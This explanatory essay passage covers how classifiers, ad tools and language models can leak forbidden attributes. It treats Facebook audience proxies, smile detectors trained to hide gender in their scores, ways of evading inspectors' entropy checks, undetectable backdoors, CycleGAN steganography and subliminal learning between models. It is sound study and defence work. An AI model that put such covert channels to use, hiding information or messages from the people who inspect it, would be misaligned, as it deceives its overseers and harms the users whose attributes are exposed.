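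Removing gender probably made so little difference because the modified tool still looked for whatever the people on the list had in common. If they are all women, much of what they have in common in their online behaviour will be typical of women. Facebook's delivery system also skews audiences, since a list with equal numbers of men and women produced an audience of about 70% men with the ordinary tool. But the ad was the same for both tools, so this skew can't explain why removing gender had so little effect.

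Facebook did not report viewers' race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated it from the audience sizes that Facebook shows to advertisers. They took an audience built from a list of Black voters in North Carolina, excluded a separate list of 900,000 Black voters, and noted how far the estimated size fell. They then repeated this with a list of 900,000 White voters. The audience from the modified tool, which omits sensitive inputs, contained about 62% of the Black voters and 12% of the White voters on the excluded lists, compared with 61% and 16% for the ordinary tool. The imbalance was therefore slightly larger with the modified tool in this comparison, but over 20 repetitions it was slightly smaller. Most people in these audiences were on neither list, so their race is unknown.

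The researchers also tried the tool as an employer might, by creating a Special Ad audience from a list of Facebook's own employees and showing it a job ad. Men made up 88% of the viewers, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer who chose the modified tool to avoid discrimination would have advertised mostly to men.

These results don't show that Facebook broke the settlement, and Sapiezynski and colleagues say they don't believe it did. The company had removed the inputs it promised to remove. Zang tested the tool again in January 2020 and January 2021 for *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, and its audiences still reflected the race of the people on the list.

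In the peer-reviewed version of their study, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) suggested that Facebook might switch off both tools for housing, job and credit ads until somebody found a better solution. In June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled with the US Justice Department and agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences. It then built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. When Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in 2025, they found that it narrowed the gaps but that advertisers paid more for each person they reached. The new system has to estimate race because it corrects the result directly, whereas the 2019 settlement had tried to get a fair result by keeping sensitive information out of the inputs.

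### Deleting the words that advertisers choose from

Facebook also let advertisers pick their audience from a menu of interests. In August 2020 it announced the removal of "African American (US)" and similar options from the menu, but kept cultural interests with similar names. Zang found that one of these, "African-American Culture", contained 75% fewer White users than the removed option, so advertisers could use it to exclude White users more effectively.

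Late in 2021 Facebook promised to go further and remove interests related to race, religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. *Facebook Promised to Remove "Sensitive" Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* describes how reporters at The Markup, an American news site, checked the result in 2022. They had begun collecting sensitive options before the change, partly from a panel of users who shared their Facebook data and partly from Facebook's suggestions to advertisers. They used estimated audience sizes to calculate how far pairs of options overlapped, and at the end of January they looked up which options were left.

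Facebook had removed "BET" (Black Entertainment Television) from the interests advertisers could target, but it kept "BET Hip Hop Awards", whose audience overlapped with the deleted one by 99%. It had also removed "Gay pride", but advertisers could still reach more than 13 million of the same users through "RuPaul's Drag Race". After "Diabetes mellitus awareness" was removed, a medical device company was advertising an insulin pen to people interested in "Sugar substitute". Facebook itself used a proxy when it advertised its own groups to people interested in the music magazine *Vibe*.

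The 99% figure measures the overlap between two interests, so it shows that deleting the first option achieved almost nothing while the second remained. It doesn't measure how accurately either option picked out Black users, because an interest in BET was itself only a proxy for being Black.

After The Markup asked about several of these options, Facebook quietly removed them too. Facebook called the clean-up "an ongoing process", which it probably is, because any new television programme or magazine can become a proxy for the people who like it. The deletions also inconvenienced people with good reasons to target a group. A recruiter for medical studies of gay and bisexual men told The Markup that he had switched from "LGBT culture" to "RuPaul's Drag Race". Recruitment was steady but had become more complicated.

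### The argument from background knowledge

The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that a provider can't protect people from every observer, even by releasing only information that has no connection with the forbidden attribute. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius had set the goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor showed that no useful release can meet this goal if there is no limit on what the observer may already know.

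In outline, the proof uses the release as a decryption key. A useful release must tell the observer something they could not have predicted. Someone who already knows that information, and also knows a secret about a person, can use the information to encrypt the secret and give the observer the result. The observer can read the secret only after the release.

Suppose a smile detector is used in a shop where exactly half of the women and half of the men smile, so its answer alone reveals nothing about gender. A clerk sends the advertising firm a note about one shopper that reads "match" for a smiling woman or an unsmiling man, and "no match" otherwise. The note alone also reveals nothing about gender, because half of the women and half of the men would get a "match". With both the note and the smile answer, the firm knows the shopper's gender for certain.

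The proof shows that a provider can't honestly promise safety against every observer regardless of what they know, even if notes like the clerk's are uncommon. The note is admittedly an artificial example, since the clerk could have told the firm the shopper's gender directly. Dwork also gave a more natural one. Suppose you know that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average woman in Lithuania. If a statistical office publishes the average, you learn her height, even if the office never measured her. Deleting her record or a field would not prevent this.

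### Limiting what the system adds

A rule can't guarantee that an observer learns nothing. The usual response is to aim instead to limit what the system adds to what the observer could already infer, which a rule may be able to do.

Dwork and her colleagues made one version of this precise with differential privacy, which requires that including or leaving out any one person's data change the probability of each possible output by no more than a set factor. The height example meets this requirement easily, since the average is almost the same with or without the woman's record. But this version relies on combining many people's data, and the smile detector reports on one face at a time. Applied to a single face, the rule would require the detector to give each answer with nearly the same probability whether or not the person was smiling.

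The smile detector needs a different baseline. One candidate is the true label, which would allow the detector's output to reveal no more about gender than "smiling" or "not smiling" does. The ordinary classifier that Malekzadeh and colleagues trained comes close to meeting this standard, at 68.2% for gender compared with 66.7% for a perfect label. They conclude that such classifiers reveal no more than an observer could infer from knowing the population. Classifiers deliberately trained to encode gender in their scores fail the same test badly, so the test can distinguish them from ordinary classifiers.

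The rule becomes harder to apply when it isn't clear who could already infer the attribute. Anyone with a suitable neural network may be able to infer a patient's race from an X-ray, but the hospital's radiologists can't see it. Whether a diagnostic model adds anything by passing race on to them depends on whose knowledge it is compared with. Facebook might similarly have argued that its data already contained the resemblance between users. But the advertisers had no access to that data, so the tool added almost everything relative to what they knew. They supplied a list of perhaps 10,000 people and received an audience of more than two million strangers, skewed the same way.

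Even with a clear baseline, the rule limits only what the system itself contributes. If nearly all the women smile and almost none of the men do, a smile detector that reports only the correct label complies fully with the rule and still reveals almost everyone's gender.

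## How a permitted score can carry a forbidden attribute

The argument for deleting an output field also depends on permitted outputs conveying only their stated meaning. A smile score of 0.83, for example, should convey only an estimated 83% chance of a smile. Ordinary smile detectors come close to this, but someone who trains a detector with a second purpose in mind can encode much more information in the score.

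Suppose the advertising firm itself supplies the shop's smile detector. The shop's manager doesn't trust the firm, so she runs the detector on her own computer and sends out only the scores. She can also inspect all the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Experiments by Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that the firm could still learn the gender of nearly every shopper.

### A provider that keeps to the rules

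Cryptographers call a party "honest but curious" if it follows the agreed procedure but tries to infer as much as it can from what it receives. Malekzadeh and colleagues extend the term to classifiers. In their scenario, a provider chooses the training data and method. A user then runs the trained classifier once on a private photograph and releases only the output. In what they call the white-box view, the user can see the whole network. In the black-box view, the user sees only the outputs, and the provider can build the network in any way.

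Write x for the photograph, y for the permitted attribute (smiling), s for the forbidden one (gender) and F for the classifier. The provider also has a decoding rule G, which turns F's output into a guess about s. On a set of test photographs,

honesty = P(the label from F(x) equals y),

curiosity = P(G(F(x)) equals s).

Honesty here means accuracy on the permitted task, and curiosity means how often the provider correctly guesses the forbidden attribute. A standard classifier is one the provider trained for honesty alone.

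*Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) had already described a dishonest developer who trains a classifier so that its users' predictions, even when shortened, help to reconstruct their inputs. A much smaller output can be enough to reveal only a single fact about the input.

This works only if the provider can see the score. In *Gecko* (2026), a system for running neural networks on encrypted data, the server returns an encrypted prediction and doesn't hold the key, so it couldn't read a message hidden in it. But many businesses want to see the score. Malekzadeh and colleagues mention an insurance company that announced it was using "non-verbal cues" in customers' videos to identify fraud. Even if the video never left the customer's phone, the insurer would need the fraud score.

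### Two answers in one number

The simplest method is to train two separate networks, one for smiling and one for gender, and round each answer to 0 or 1. The provider then outputs

score = 0.8 × smile + 0.2 × gender,

where smile is 1 for a smiling face and gender is 1 for a man. Only four scores are possible:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Not smiling | 0 | 0.2 |
| Smiling | 0.8 | 1 |

Every smiling face scores above 0.5 and every other face scores below it, so the detector is exactly as accurate as the smile network alone. The firm can also look up the gender in the table. Any unequal weights would work, but with equal weights a smiling woman and an unsmiling man would both score 0.5, and the firm could not tell them apart.

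Malekzadeh and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which the two attributes were independent and a straight line could separate the two values of each. The mixture got both attributes right every time. A single logistic regression, a classifier that can draw only one straight line, gained accuracy on one attribute only by losing it on the other, and its honesty and curiosity always added up to 1.5. Combining two such classifiers only doubles the capacity, but that was enough to avoid the trade-off. Without the rounding, the mixture's accuracy fell to 99% for the permitted attribute and 95% for the forbidden one.

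A manager would probably ask questions if she noticed that her detector produced only four different scores, and if she looked inside she would find two networks. The mixture also needs at least as many output classes as the forbidden attribute has values. A more careful provider would train a single network with a familiar design.

### Hiding gender in the detector's confidence

Most people who use a smile score care only which side of 0.5 it falls on, so its distance from 0.5 can encode another attribute, such as sex. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 both count as "smiling", but the first has an entropy of 0.29 bits and the second 0.81 bits. A provider can train the network to give women scores near 0 or 1 and men scores closer to 0.5.

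Training adjusts a network's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a classifier, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Malekzadeh and colleagues add a term whose sign depends on the forbidden attribute:

loss for a woman's photograph = βʸ × cross-entropy + βˢ × H(score),

loss for a man's photograph = βʸ × cross-entropy − βˢ × H(score).

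H(score) is the entropy of the split that the score describes, and the two β values set how much each goal counts. Lower entropy reduces the loss for a woman, so training pushes her score towards 0 or 1. Higher entropy reduces the loss for a man, so training pulls his score towards the middle, while the cross-entropy term tends to keep it on the correct side. The firm decodes a score by calculating its entropy and guessing "man" if the entropy exceeds a threshold. Malekzadeh and colleagues call this the regularised attack. It works only for attributes with two values.

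In their more general version, the parameterised attack, the classifier learns during training how to encode the forbidden attribute in its output. The provider trains it alongside a small second network, the decoder, which predicts the attribute from that output. For each batch of photographs, the provider first updates the decoder to improve its predictions, then updates the classifier so that its output works for both the permitted task and the decoder.

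The mathematics behind this comes from the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping whatever bears on a chosen question. Here there are two questions. With ŷ for the output, the provider looks for the classifier that minimises

βˣ I(ŷ; x) − βʸ I(ŷ; y) − βˢ I(ŷ; s).

Minimising this expression discards information about the photograph in general but keeps information about smiling and gender. A network that always gives the same output for the same photograph has I(ŷ; x) = H(ŷ). The uncertainty about smiling and gender before anyone sees an output is fixed by the population, so the provider can equally well minimise

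βˣ H(ŷ) + βʸ H(y|ŷ) + βˢ H(s|ŷ).

The provider can't calculate H(s|ŷ) exactly because the true probabilities are unknown, so it trains the system to reduce the decoder's expected cross-entropy, which is never lower than H(s|ŷ). Setting βˢ to zero gives an ordinary classifier. Based on the formula, an inspector might look for high-entropy outputs, since an output that carries two attributes should tend to have higher entropy than one that carries a single attribute.

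### What the smile detector gave away

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested the attacks on the CelebA photographs, with a network of about 250,000 weights and a decoder of a few thousand. They ran each experiment five times. Their ordinary smile detector was 92.2% accurate. The table shows the results, in percentages, when they used the parameterised attack to train the detector to carry one other attribute as well.

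| Hidden attribute | Guessed from the ordinary detector | Guessed from the curious detector | Curious detector's accuracy on smiles | A classifier trained openly for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68.2 | 97.2 | 92.4 | 97.7 |
| Mouth open | 79.6 | 93.4 | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0 | 88.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 |
| Wavy hair | 57.9 | 76.7 | 92.2 | 77.3 |

For gender, the curious detector raised the attacker's accuracy from roughly the base rate to 97.2%, and it was no worse at detecting smiles. In every row, the attacker did almost as well as with a classifier built openly for the hidden attribute. The attack's success therefore depends on how easy the attribute is to recognise in a photograph, and hardly at all on its correlation with smiling. An open mouth is far more closely correlated with smiling than gender is, yet gender was easier to leak.

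These figures come from the detector's two raw outputs, one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling". Software usually converts them into probabilities with softmax, a function that exponentiates each output and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to both raw outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged. A provider who receives the raw outputs can therefore hide information in that shared amount, but softmax removes it.

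When the output was a single probability, the parameterised attack had to trade smile accuracy against gender accuracy. At one setting it guessed gender correctly 79.4% of the time and kept smile accuracy at 91.7%. At another it reached 92.7% for gender, but smile accuracy fell to 90.2%. The regularised attack did better, with 94.2% for gender at a smile accuracy of 91.7%. So one ordinary-looking probability is enough to leak gender, while accuracy on the permitted task drops by about half a percentage point.

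Malekzadeh and colleagues also tried to hide race in a gender classifier's outputs, using UTKFace, a set of 23,705 face photographs. An attacker who saw the ordinary classifier's raw outputs could tell whether someone was White 58.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing "not White". An attacker who saw the curious classifier's raw outputs was right 86.9% of the time. Both classifiers were 90.2% accurate on gender. The regularised attack on the single probability was right about whether someone was White 82.3% of the time, with gender accuracy at 89.7%.

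Attributes with more possible values were harder to encode. With race divided into five groups, the raw outputs still revealed the right group 74.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the ordinary classifier. The single probability revealed it only about 51% of the time, even at a setting that lowered gender accuracy by almost three points.

A customer who trains a new model to replace the provider's can still copy the hidden code. One common way to train a replacement is distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network's probabilities. Malekzadeh and colleagues simulated a customer who used a curious smile detector and unlabelled photographs to train a student half the detector's size. The student learned the hidden code along with how to detect smiles. The attacker could guess gender from the student's outputs with 91.6% accuracy, against 92.7% for the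 teacher, although the student was trained without gender labels.

### How far ordinary classifiers are innocent

The ordinary smile detector leaks little, but other experiments suggest that how much a classifier leaks depends on its task and how many numbers it returns. If every ordinary classifier leaked as little as the smile detector, a provider with no second purpose would satisfy the premise about stated meaning fairly well.

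In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained ordinary classifiers without giving them race or sex, then tried to guess these attributes from the outputs. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, which is 50% for blind guessing. One classifier predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They could guess sex with 58% accuracy when they saw only this classifier's yes-or-no label, and with 68% accuracy when they saw its score. For race, the figures were 56% and 61%. On a set of criminal records, the score gave no advantage over the label.

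Larger sets of scores can reveal more. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) compared the raw scores that honestly trained face classifiers gave an unknown face with those they gave reference faces. With an emotion classifier, this method identified the correct person among 47 computer-generated people about 48% of the time on one network design and almost every time on another. These faces were probably easier to match than real photographs taken on different days. With age classifiers, the same method guessed gender correctly only 55% to 61% of the time. It identified the correct ethnic group out of five 32% to 38% of the time, which is better than random guessing but worse than always guessing "White", the label on 42.5% of UTKFace photographs.

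RAND's security guidance *Input Extraction* lists "overconfident outputs or probability distributions" among the things attackers can exploit to infer sensitive facts about a user's input. For the two-class smile score, though, the difference between 68% and 97% comes almost entirely from how the provider trained the detector.

### What changes if the shop sends only a label

Suppose the manager adds a line of her own code that rounds every score to "smiling" or "not smiling" before it leaves the shop. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 now look the same, so the firm can no longer use differences in confidence to signal gender. It can still use the detector to pass on information about gender, but only by making it give wrong answers about smiles.

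The price is easy to work out for a population in which half the people are smiling, half are men, and the two attributes are independent. Say the firm guesses "woman" when it receives "smiling" and "man" otherwise. Smiling women and unsmiling men make up half of the population. For them, a correct answer about the smile also produces a correct guess about gender, so the firm can score two out of two. For smiling men and unsmiling women, any answer is right about one attribute and wrong about the other. The average is therefore at most ½ × 2 + ½ × 1, and

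smile accuracy + gender accuracy ≤ 1.5.

If the firm reverses its guesses, the two halves of the population swap roles and the limit stays the same. If it ignores the answer, it gets gender right half the time, and since smile accuracy can't exceed 1, the sum is again at most 1.5. Choosing among these strategies at random only averages their results, so the limit still holds. Malekzadeh and colleagues observed this trade-off for logistic regression, but with a one-bit output it applies to every detector, regardless of its size or training.

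A detector that is 92% accurate on smiles can therefore reveal gender with at most 58% accuracy. To reach that limit, the firm would have to use the entire 8% of wrong answers to encode gender, reporting some unsmiling women as "smiling" and some smiling men as "not smiling".

The same counting works for CelebA, although its attributes are unbalanced and not quite independent. If the firm guesses "woman" for "smiling" and "man" for "not smiling", the smile and gender accuracies add up to at most about 1.57. At 92% smile accuracy, the firm would be right about gender at most 65% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing "woman". One line of code that rounds the score would thus reduce the firm's success rate from 97% to what it could achieve without seeing the classifier's answers.

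Aalmoes and colleagues prove a related result that an inspector could use. For a hard label, the best balanced accuracy that an attacker can reach is

½ × (1 + gap),

where the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of receiving a given label. In the balanced example, the worst possible detector with 92% accuracy reports 58% of women and 42% of men as "smiling". The gap is 0.16, and the formula again gives 58%. The manager could estimate the gap from a sample of shoppers whose gender she knows, without understanding the network at all. She would not learn the cause, because a perfectly truthful detector would produce the same gap in a shop where 58% of the women and 42% of the men really were smiling.

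A hard label can also reveal more to an observer who already knows a lot about the person. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a health app that recommends insulin. Someone who sees the recommendation and knows the user's other details can work out a narrow range for the user's body-mass index. The proposed defence runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and releases a label that stays stable for similar inputs. In one test, this widened the median range of values compatible with the label from 23.5 to about 30. The defence is aimed at outsiders who see the label. Because the service has to apply it, it would not help against a provider who wants the information.

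### A hundred photographs of one person

The limit of 1.5 applies to a single answer. Suppose the shop's cameras photograph a regular customer 100 times, the firm can tell that the answers belong to the same person, and each answer independently has a 58% chance of pointing to the right gender. The number of right answers then averages 58, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.58 × 0.42), or about 4.9, so a majority points to the right gender about 94% of the time.

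This is nearly as good as what the firm got from the single probability score, even though every message was only "smiling" or "not smiling". A cap on the number of answers about each person would limit how much the firm could infer.

However, real photographs are unlikely to be independent. A hundred frames from one visit would show much the same expression, and a detector that misclassified one would probably misclassify most of the others. The code also relies on people smiling about half the time. It would fail for a woman who never smiled, since the detector in the example labels only 16% of unsmiling women as "smiling". The 94% therefore applies under favourable conditions, with varied photographs of people whose expressions also vary.

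### Can an inspector tell the difference?

Measuring accuracy on the permitted task does not help detect the forbidden attribute, since the curious smile detector was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Malekzadeh and colleagues think that learning a second attribute can sometimes stop a network from memorising accidental details of its training photographs.

The entropy of the outputs looks more promising for detecting a curious classifier, but a provider can lower it. In one experiment the permitted attribute was age and the hidden one was race, each divided into three groups. The ordinary classifier's outputs had an average entropy of 0.48 bits and the curious one's had 0.63. By giving more weight to the βˣ term, which penalises entropy, Malekzadeh and colleagues lowered the curious classifier's entropy to 0.36 bits, below the ordinary one's. The attacker's accuracy on race fell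 only from 83.0% to 82.0%. Accuracy fell further when the provider received only probabilities. At one setting, strong entropy minimisation reduced it from 73.3% to 56.3%, no better than with an ordinary classifier. But a provider who had put more weight on race from the start still achieved 70.3%, with about the same entropy as an ordinary classifier trained with the same penalty.

A suspicious user could instead try to damage the hidden code by pruning the network (setting its smallest weights to zero). Pruning up to half of the network's weights left accuracy on the permitted task more or less intact. In some settings it hurt the hidden code more than the permitted task, but the attacker's accuracy generally stayed high. Pruning more than half damaged both the hidden code and performance on the permitted task.

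For honestly trained models, Ghorbel and colleagues recommend a related defence of using the smallest network that still does its job. This seems less useful against a model deliberately trained to encode a forbidden attribute. When Malekzadeh and colleagues trained progressively smaller networks to encode both age and race, accuracy on the two fell together, from 81% for age and 83% for race to about 63% for each.

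The inspector's most direct test is to run the attack, since 97% accuracy would be hard to explain away. *Dikaios* (2022) proposes using such attacks to audit classifiers, and Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators could run them through a provider's API. But the inspector has to know which attribute to look for and needs data labelled with it, and the best data often belongs to the providers under suspicion.

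The provider could also encrypt the hidden bit. Suppose the last digit of a long score is even for women and odd for men, but the rule is reversed for some scores, depending on a secret key and the earlier digits. To anyone without the key, the last digit looks random for both groups, so a decoder trained on the scores would not find the hidden bit. Rounding off the last digit would still remove it.

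If the detector runs on the shop's own computer, the key has to be somewhere in the network, but the manager may not be able to find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, a provider can tamper with certain networks so that no efficient test distinguishes them from honestly trained ones, even with full access to the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to networks that have gone through a procedure for making their workings unreadable. These backdoors respond to specially altered inputs, whereas a curious smile detector has to encode the gender of every ordinary shopper. The proofs therefore don't settle whether an inspector could find a curious detector, but they do rule out an efficient test that catches every kind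 of tampering.

Recent work on language models is a little more encouraging. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) found that when models were trained to hide secrets in their text with a keyed code, a defender without the key could still detect the hiding from the models' internal representations. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a reliably recoverable hidden message must leave a statistical trace in those representations. Neither result covers classifiers that return a single score, and detection requires access to the model's internals.

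Customers of a cloud service don't have that access, and they can't easily check that the model answering their requests is the one an inspector approved. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that a provider might serve a different model from the one the customer expects. The shop's manager avoids this problem by running the detector herself, and her rounding code works the same way whichever version of the detector the firm supplies.

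## How images and free text can carry a forbidden attribute

Rounding protects the smile score because it leaves the provider nothing to choose except the answer itself. A service that returns sentences or pictures leaves much more to choose. Suppose the shop's detector answers in words. It could write "The customer is smiling in this photo", but "shopper", "visitor" or "person" would do as well as "customer", "smiles" as well as "is smiling", and "picture" as well as "photo". That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 sentences with the same meaning. A free choice among N equally good wordings can carry up to log₂ N bits, so here it can carry

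log₂ 16 = 4 bits

in addition to the answer about the smile. Nine such sentences could carry 36 bits, enough to give everyone on Earth a different message. Gender needs only one bit, and therefore only two wordings.

Free wording also lets a detector hide gender in its output without losing smile accuracy. With a hard label, smile accuracy and gender accuracy could add up to at most 1.5 in the balanced example. A detector that writes "customer" for women and "shopper" for men can report smiles and reveal gender correctly every time, which brings the sum to 2.

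The four bits are a maximum, though, and a detector need not use them. If it chooses between "customer" and "shopper" by tossing a coin, the word carries no information about gender. The word becomes a clue only if its probability differs between women and men. If the detector writes "customer" for 60% of the women and 40% of the men, the word is as good a clue as a smile was in the invented shop. A language model could learn such a difference from its training text without anyone planning it.

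### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the classic version of this problem in 1983. A warden lets two accomplices in separate cells exchange messages as long as he can read every one. He hopes to trick one of them with a forged message, so the prisoners insist on adding a code to each message that proves who wrote it. The warden agrees because he can still read the text. But if several codes are valid for the same text, the writer can choose among them, and that choice can carry an escape plan.

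Simmons called this a subliminal channel. With ordinary encryption, the warden can see that a message is secret, but here he reads an innocent text with a valid code and has no reason to stop it. The shop's manager is in the same position if she checks the detector's sentences one at a time, because each one is true and only about smiling.

Simmons later found subliminal channels in digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic message. Some signature schemes let the signer pick a random number, and that number can carry hidden bits. Cryptographers then designed protocols in which the sender must prove they followed the rules. Yvo Desmedt pointed out that a sender could still send one bit by failing the proof on purpose.

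### Details hidden in a map

An image can hide far more data than a sentence. A colour photograph with a million pixels usually stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, and people can't see a change of one in any of them. A sender could hide three million bits by setting only the last binary digit of each number.

A neural network can learn to hide information in pictures without anyone intending it. CycleGAN is a system that converts one kind of picture into another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training had two goals. The results had to pass for real maps and real photographs, and a picture converted to the other kind and back had to match the original. For a photograph x, this means

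G(F(x)) ≈ x.

An ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a photograph, because it leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of trees. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared precisely, although that area of the map looked solid grey.

F had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint pattern, which became visible when Chu and colleagues boosted the contrast. To test the pattern, they added random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map. This was too little for a person to notice, but it disrupted the reconstruction almost as badly as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

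In another test, they painted a tree into two copies of a photograph, in a different place in each, and measured how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

G had also adapted to the code. By adding a faint signal to almost any map, Chu and colleagues could make G produce an aerial photograph of their choice. As training progressed, a weaker signal was enough.

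Nobody designed this code. The provider of a curious smile detector deliberately includes the forbidden attribute in the training goal, but CycleGAN was trained only to produce realistic pictures and good reconstructions, and hiding details was a way to achieve both. Gender could get into a picture in the same way. Suppose the shop replaces each face with a cartoon meant to show the smile but conceal the person's gender, and its engineers train the cartoon network together with a second network that restores the original face. If the second network can restore faces it wasn't trained on well enough to show gender, the cartoons must contain information about gender, however neutral they look. Anyone with a copy of the second network could extract that information.

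Later researchers used CycleGAN to hide information in images on purpose. The survey *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a scheme that relies on CycleGAN's ability to reverse its own conversions. A deliberate code may be harder to destroy than an accidental one. The code in the maps was probably so fragile because nothing disturbed the maps between F and G during training, but a sender who expects the receiver's software to compress every picture can train a model to produce a code that survives compression.

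Chu and colleagues suggested adding a channel to the map for the missing details, so that F would not have to hide them. This remedy doesn't suit a forbidden attribute, because the added channel would be much like the output field that the provider deleted.

### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Text can also carry information that its readers can't find. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the "teacher", a standing instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The instruction wasn't in the student's training data, but the student often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

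A model trained on numbers generated by a biased model can become strongly biased in the same way. In an experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, initially named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. The share rose to 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats, compared with 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

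A list of numbers can easily hold a hidden signal. In a typical version of the task, the teacher appends up to ten numbers of at most three digits to a list. Ten such numbers can carry about 100 bits, and almost any ten are an acceptable answer.

Some of the signal may lie in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only the frequencies of the first numbers in its lists. These random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small language models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family. Earlier experiments on larger models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect, so the order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

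The student doesn't always acquire exactly the teacher's preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". They compared 30 possible answers in each of 900 tests, and in 75% of the tests some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in models that process images as well as text, although its strength varies with the model and the animal.

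### The dispute over subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same model. In June 2026, two groups argued that the effect was even narrower.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular training shortcut. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

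The effect also depended on context. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's standard opening instruction. When the test used the same instruction, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time at the best rank. When the test had no opening instruction, the figure was 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offered an explanation of how the preference passes from teacher to student. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal calculations. They found that "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one from the teacher's number lists. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote those lists eliminated nearly all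 of the effect. For four animals, the vector had no influence on a model's stated preference, and none of those preferences passed to the student.

Blank and colleagues also drew three conclusions that later experiments contradict: that subliminal learning does not work between different models, that it happens only with low-rank training, and that it requires an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

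In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the comparison of ranks in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, but tuned the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for all ranks, which was much too low for the smallest add-ons. After tuning, the smallest add-ons showed the strongest effect. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also produced a strong preference, so LoRA can't be the cause. Training without an adaptive optimiser also worked, given enough different lists.

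Feng and colleagues suspect that restricting the training favours simple changes to the student, and that "prefers cats" is a simple change that fits all the lists at once. This hypothesis is unconfirmed. Their results don't refute the finding about context, because the experiments used the same opening instruction in training and testing.

Tang and colleagues tested how closely related the two models have to be. They trained students under many different settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group had:

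| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much weaker without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language.

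Preferences pass between different models more easily when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher that likes, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and the researchers remove every answer that mentions the country or seems to hint at it. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify by reading the remaining text. The transfer between different models may therefore rely on faint but ordinary clues that the filter missed.

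### From a model's preferences to a user's attributes

Subliminal learning shows that preferences can pass from one model to another, which is different from leaking a fact about a user. The teacher's preference for cats influences all of perhaps 10,000 lists, and the student acquires it by training on them. A user's gender, by contrast, varies between users, and an observer may see only one reply. To show that a user's attribute leaks, an experiment would have to find that the model's replies vary with the attribute and that an observer can use the difference to infer it.

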